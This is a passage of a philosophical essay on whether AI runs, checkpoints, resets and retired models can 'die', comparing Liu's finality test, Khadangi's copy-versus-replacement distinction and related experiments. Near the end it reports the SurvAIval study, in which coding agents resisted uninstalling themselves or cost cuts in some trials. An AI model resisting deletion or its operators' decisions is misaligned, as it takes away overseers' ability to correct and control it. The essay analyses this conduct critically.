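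The checkpoint also does not lower the run's termination risk, since it becomes useful only after the run has ended. Unlike the imaginary cell's standby drip, which could keep a process going without the rest of the network, a stored checkpoint does not keep any process going.

#### Restoration after a failure

Restoration starts a new run and does not save the one that failed, so its effect on termination risk depends on whether one counts single runs or the whole series. Suppose a program's runs fail at a constant rate, on average once every 100 hours, and a restart works 99 times out of 100. Over any ten hours, a run has about a 9.5% chance of ending, and the series has about a 0.1% chance.

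Dependence on the program's own activity also differs between the run and the series. Suppose the program does some of its own upkeep, and its runs would fail about once an hour without it. A single run would then almost never last ten hours without the upkeep, so nearly all of the run's survival is due to the program's own activity. The series would still have about a 90% chance of lasting ten hours, so only about 9% of its survival is due to that activity. Reliable restarts take over the series' upkeep but leave each run as dependent as it was.

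A restored run also permanently loses the memory and learning it gained after the last save, even if the restart works perfectly. If the operators save the state every hour, a failure at a random moment destroys half an hour's worth on average.

#### A reset at a fixed time

If an operator ends every run at step 1,000, each run is certain to end by then, whatever the system does. The system's activity can still determine whether the run gets that far. For example, a simulated forager that would starve at step 200 without food depends on its own foraging to survive the next 800 steps. No run survives past the reset, so over longer periods there is no survival for the system's activity to explain.

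A run can therefore have the highest possible termination risk even though its ending is not final. Resets like this are routine in reinforcement learning. They usually return the simulated world to its starting point but keep what the agent has learned, so one also has to specify which state the reset restores.

Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, interprets machine learning through Heidegger's philosophy and concludes that a learning agent has nothing at stake. In Shakeri's account, a language model's death is only the end of an episode, after which the model resets, and a learning agent has "infinite lives". Shakeri adds that these agents weight future rewards less than present ones only to keep the total finite, not because they are mortal.

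That may be why engineers discount rewards, but discounting can also be interpreted as a chance of ending. Suppose one agent gives each step 99% of the weight of the step before. Another gives every step equal weight but has a 1% chance of ending after each one. The two agents assign the same expected value to every plan, so the discounting agent acts as if it could end at any moment. If it lacks something that mortal beings have, it lacks finality rather than a chance of ending. Shakeri's conclusion therefore needs the further premise that only a final ending can give a system something at stake.

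Brunet reaches a different conclusion about a planned ending. Brunet's "delegate" is a partial copy of a person that runs for a limited time on a single task and ends by sending back a short report, which cannot contain everything that happened to it. Brunet holds that the delegate has stakes within its task because nobody rolls it back, so its termination is genuine. The state it started from still exists, and someone could start a second delegate from there, but not from the state the first had reached, because only the report remains of that state.

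Shakeri's agent and Brunet's delegate both end on schedule, and both leave a state from which another run can start. The two accounts differ on whether losing a single run's history is a serious loss. Measuring how much the run depends on its own activity or how likely it is to end would not settle this.

#### A retired model

Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a page for developers who use the company's Claude language models, defines a retired model as one that is no longer available, so requests to it fail. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, announced in November 2025, Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It says this means it is not "irreversibly closing any doors", and it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

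A retired model may still answer questions every day, or it may not be run at all. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company kept the model available to paying users of its chat service, and to developers on request. It did not promise to do the same for every model.

When nobody is running a model, there is no process that could depend on its own activity or be at risk of ending. The weights may be very safe, but their survival depends on the company, not on anything the model does. Even if the weights are certain to survive, the chance that the model will ever run again could be close to zero, since someone also has to pay for the computing.

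### Liu's test for a real ending

Liu (2026), in *Time Without Death*, uses finality to test whether a machine can die in the sense that people do. Liu calls an agent's ending constitutive only if no outside party can exempt the agent from it. Liu argues that the lifespans programmers have given simulated agents for decades fail this test, because an experimenter decides which agents die, when and by what rule, and can always exempt one. The test does not depend on whether the agent experiences anything.

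Liu mentions several ways to exempt an agent, with different effects. Switching off the rule that ends the agent lowers its termination risk. Restoring the agent from a checkpoint after the run has ended makes the ending less final but doesn't reduce its likelihood. Copying the weights elsewhere doesn't affect the run, and it affects what follows only if someone runs the copy.

The test does not measure self-dependence. A uranium atom passes it because nobody has a practical way to stop the atom from decaying or to bring it back afterwards, yet the atom does nothing to keep itself in existence. If scientists learned to rebuild a dead bacterium exactly from a record, the bacterium would fail the test, but it would still die without its metabolism.

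Much also depends on what "can" means. A surgeon can exempt a patient from dying of appendicitis, but not from dying. Liu concedes that no behavioral experiment can show that human death is constitutive, rather than a fate nobody happens to be able to exempt people from. If it is only such a fate, a new medical technique could make human death stop being constitutive without changing anyone's body.

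### Liu's experiments

Liu predicts that machines can learn how mortal beings behave, but that this knowledge will motivate them only if their own end is inescapable. Most of the experiments use populations of simple simulated learners.

#### Skill lost or copied at death

In the main experiment, each agent tries to match a hidden string of zeros and ones, improving its own string by small changes. Agents die and newcomers replace them at the same rate in every condition. The conditions differ only in what happens to a dead agent's skill:

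- The successor receives a copy of the skill.
- The skill disappears, except for what the agent put into a shared record of limited size.
- The successor starts from scratch.

Liu measured how well completely new agents did with only the shared record. Under copying, experienced individuals scored about 0.93, but newcomers with the record scored about 0.50, the same as guessing. When death destroyed the skill, individuals scored about 0.92 and newcomers with the record about 0.93. The population whose successors started from scratch stopped improving.

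Liu concludes that a population builds up a culture it can pass on only if death means loss. As Liu acknowledges, much of this result follows from the design. Under copying, the record stayed empty because Liu modeled the agents as having no need to write in it, not because they chose not to. Newcomers who relied on the record therefore had nothing to learn from.

#### Provision for a successor

In another experiment, an observer agent saw other agents leave records before they died, and saw that the records helped the survivors. It could then choose to make a sacrifice to provide for its own successor. Observers learned the pattern equally well, scoring about 0.9, whether or not they could escape death by being copied. Those that could not escape provided for a successor at a rate of about 0.95, compared with about 0.05 for those that could.

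The difference remained when Liu disguised the situation and removed the cue about death, so the agents were probably not just imitating what they had seen. Liu takes this as evidence that an ending motivates only an agent that cannot escape it. A simpler explanation is that making provision is worthwhile only if something would otherwise be lost. Someone with good insurance has less reason to save for emergencies, but may feel the same way about disaster as someone without it.

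#### Trust with and without rollback

Liu also had agents play a trust game in which one agent could invest in another. The second agent could commit to rewarding the investment but would gain by breaking that commitment. When commitments were irreversible, investment settled at about 0.95 and agents honored nearly all their commitments. When agents could roll back a move, investment fell to about 0.05.

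This makes sense, because a promise gives no protection if the person who made it can undo it. But the result concerns whether an agent can take back an action, which is a separate question from whether the agent can end. An immortal agent could make binding promises as long as it could not undo its moves, and mortality would not make an agent's promises binding if the agent could secretly undo its moves.

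#### Letting evolution decide

The results were much weaker when Liu made the tendency to leave records an inherited trait that carried a penalty. Averaged over the task, the trait evolved no further when death destroyed skills than when copying preserved them. It had an advantage at one level of difficulty, where the task was too hard to relearn within a lifetime, but none at a neighboring level. Liu attributes this to newcomers usually relearning the skill for themselves, so the benefit of leaving a record seldom outweighed the penalty. Loss may make records necessary for a skill to last, but agents will not necessarily evolve to leave them.

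#### A known last round

Liu tested a language model in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. When the model knew which round was last, it tended to betray its partner near the end, an effect Liu measured at about 0.89. The effect fell to exactly zero when Liu removed the game's name and gave the actions neutral labels. The test was small, with only three repetitions, but it suggests that the model recognized a familiar game rather than responding to the approaching end itself.

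### Why the results do not separate dependence from risk

Liu's main experiment varies neither self-dependence nor termination risk. Agents die at the same rate in every condition, so their termination risk is the same. No agent has to maintain itself to keep from running down, so self-dependence is absent throughout. The conditions differ in finality, meaning what remains after an agent dies and, in the trust game, whether an agent can undo a move. These differences clearly affect behavior.

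An experiment that separated the two notions would need agents that do some work to stay in operation. The experimenter could then vary how likely the agents are to end, how much their survival depends on their own work, and whether a copy replaces them. These should be varied independently. If the safer agents were also the ones with copies, for example, either the safety or the copies could explain a change in behavior.

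The experimenter would also have to separate the effects of an agent's beliefs about resets from the effects of actual resets. Brunet proposes an experiment in which some agents believe they can be reset and others do not, while the operators reset some agents in each group. Brunet predicts that signs of caution and commitment will depend on the agent's beliefs and its record of its own resources and promises, not on whether operators can secretly reset it. Actual resets could still matter, because if someone secretly reverses an agent's losses, the agent will have different resources to consult.

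Behavior that looks like self-preservation may not concern the agent's own ending. *SurvAIval* (2026) describes a test in which someone asks a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory. The agent showed self-preserving behavior in 10% of trials, and in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. The agent would have ended in the same way in both versions, but in the second, other people would have lost the notes.

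In another comparison, agents resisted a cost cut at least as often when it would remove an ordinary tool (64%) as when it would remove the agent itself (51%). *SurvAIval* cautions that an agent's stated reasons do not establish its motives. Even so, these figures are a reason not to treat resistance to deletion as a measure of what an agent has at stake in its own existence.

### Being copyable and being replaced

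Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, distinguishes being copyable from being replaced, which Liu's test treats alike. A process is copyable if someone can reproduce the information that describes it. It is replaced if it stops and another process carries on from that information. A saved file makes a program copyable, but the program is not replaced until someone stops it and starts another process from the file.

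Khadangi illustrates this with two identical copies of an advanced program, called Mirror and Heir. At regular intervals, the process running Mirror terminates, and other software loads Mirror's stored memory into a new process, which continues the conversation. Heir keeps running in the same process. It controls the resources that keep it operating, some of its decisions permanently change how it works, and its mistakes can destroy information that no checkpoint preserves.

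Both programs can produce the same sentence expressing worry that a decision will change them forever. In Khadangi's view, only Heir is bound by the consequences, because a single continuing process inherits them. Khadangi adds that an unused backup would not directly affect Mirror's status if nobody ever replaced the process.

The example changes several things at once, since Heir is continuous, manages its own resources and can suffer irreversible losses. These features need not occur together. A program might run for years without replacement, as Heir does, but depend on technicians for all its upkeep and hardly at all on its own activity. Another program might obtain its own power and repair its own hardware, yet move to a new process every night. Its hardware would depend on the program's activity much more than in the first case, although no single process lasted longer than a day.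 Khadangi's distinction is about continuity, so by itself it does not show which program has more at stake.

#### The restart trials

Khadangi tested the distinction on language models small enough to examine in detail. One set of experiments gave four models a small extra memory that they could write to and that affected their later output. Making an unused copy of this memory did not change the measured output in any of 96 comparisons. This is expected, since nothing reads the copy, but it confirms Brunet's point in a working system.

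A stricter test used the same four models with three prompts each. Khadangi saved the state of the computation, terminated the process, and had a new process resume from the saved state. In all 12 trials, the new process reproduced the original computation exactly, with no difference in the output probabilities or the measured internal activity.

Khadangi classifies the restarted process as the start of a new causal history because the old process had ended and only a detached record linked the two. This classification was part of the experiment's design, not a finding. The trials show that replacing the process can leave a computation exactly as it was, so an observer could not detect the replacement from the computation alone, but they do not show that the replacement matters.

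It is also hard to say exactly when a process has been replaced. Khadangi allows a process to pause and resume, or to move to different hardware, as long as a physical chain of causes carries its state across the gap. When a laptop hibernates, it writes the contents of its memory to its own disk, cuts the power, and later reads them back. The process paused if the disk is part of it, but ended and was replaced by a new one if the disk is an outside record, and the physical events are the same either way. A frozen bacterium is a clearer case of pausing, because the same membrane and enzymes resume their work when it thaws.

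#### A separate conjecture about consciousness

Khadangi also conjectures that a process is minimally conscious if and only if its own choices shape the conditions of its later choices within one continuing causal history. The restart trials did not measure experience, and Khadangi says they provide no evidence for the conjecture.

One can accept the distinction between copying and replacement without accepting this conjecture, because whether replacement ends a process is a question about causes. The conjecture has much stronger consequences, including that a bacterium would be minimally conscious if it met the conditions and that a single organism might contain several conscious subjects.

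### A person with an unknown copy

Khadangi's remark about unused backups suggests that the mere existence of a file somewhere else cannot change what a system depends on now. This is a general reply to anyone who thinks that copying removes what a system has at stake.

If having a backup meant that nothing mattered to a program, it would also mean that nothing mattered to a person who had one. Suppose someone secretly scanned a woman last night and stored a record from which a machine could build a perfect duplicate of her. She still has to breathe, and she would still die within minutes if her heart stopped. She is as likely to die this week as she was before the scan. If she burns her hand, it hurts as much as it would have without the scan.

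The record could matter after her death if someone used it to make a duplicate. It is hard to say whether the duplicate would be her, but the reply does not depend on that. If the duplicate would be someone else, her death is as final as it would be without the record. If it would be her, her death need not be final, but she still needs air this morning and her hand still hurts.

Telling her about the record might change her behavior. She might take up a dangerous sport if she expected to wake up again after a fatal accident. Brunet expects this kind of effect in agents that believe someone can reset them. The change would come from her belief, so a convincing lie about the record would have the same effect.

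A scheduled replacement would affect her more directly by raising her termination risk, but it would not change her self-dependence. If someone were going to destroy her body at midnight and build the duplicate before morning, her body would be certain to end that night, whatever she did. Until midnight, it would depend on her heartbeat and breathing as before, and an injury at noon would still hurt.

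Froese would resist the comparison between the woman and a program, since he identifies a virtual agent, but not an organism, with its organization. On that view, the two differ in what they are, and the backup is irrelevant. The virtual agent could return even if nobody had saved it, since someone could in principle write the same program again. It also could not be self-dependent, because an organization, like a recipe, does not run down when nobody uses it.

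The reply applies only to a system that already depends on its own activity. Deleting every backup of an ordinary chatbot might make its next ending final, but the chatbot would do no more to maintain itself than before.
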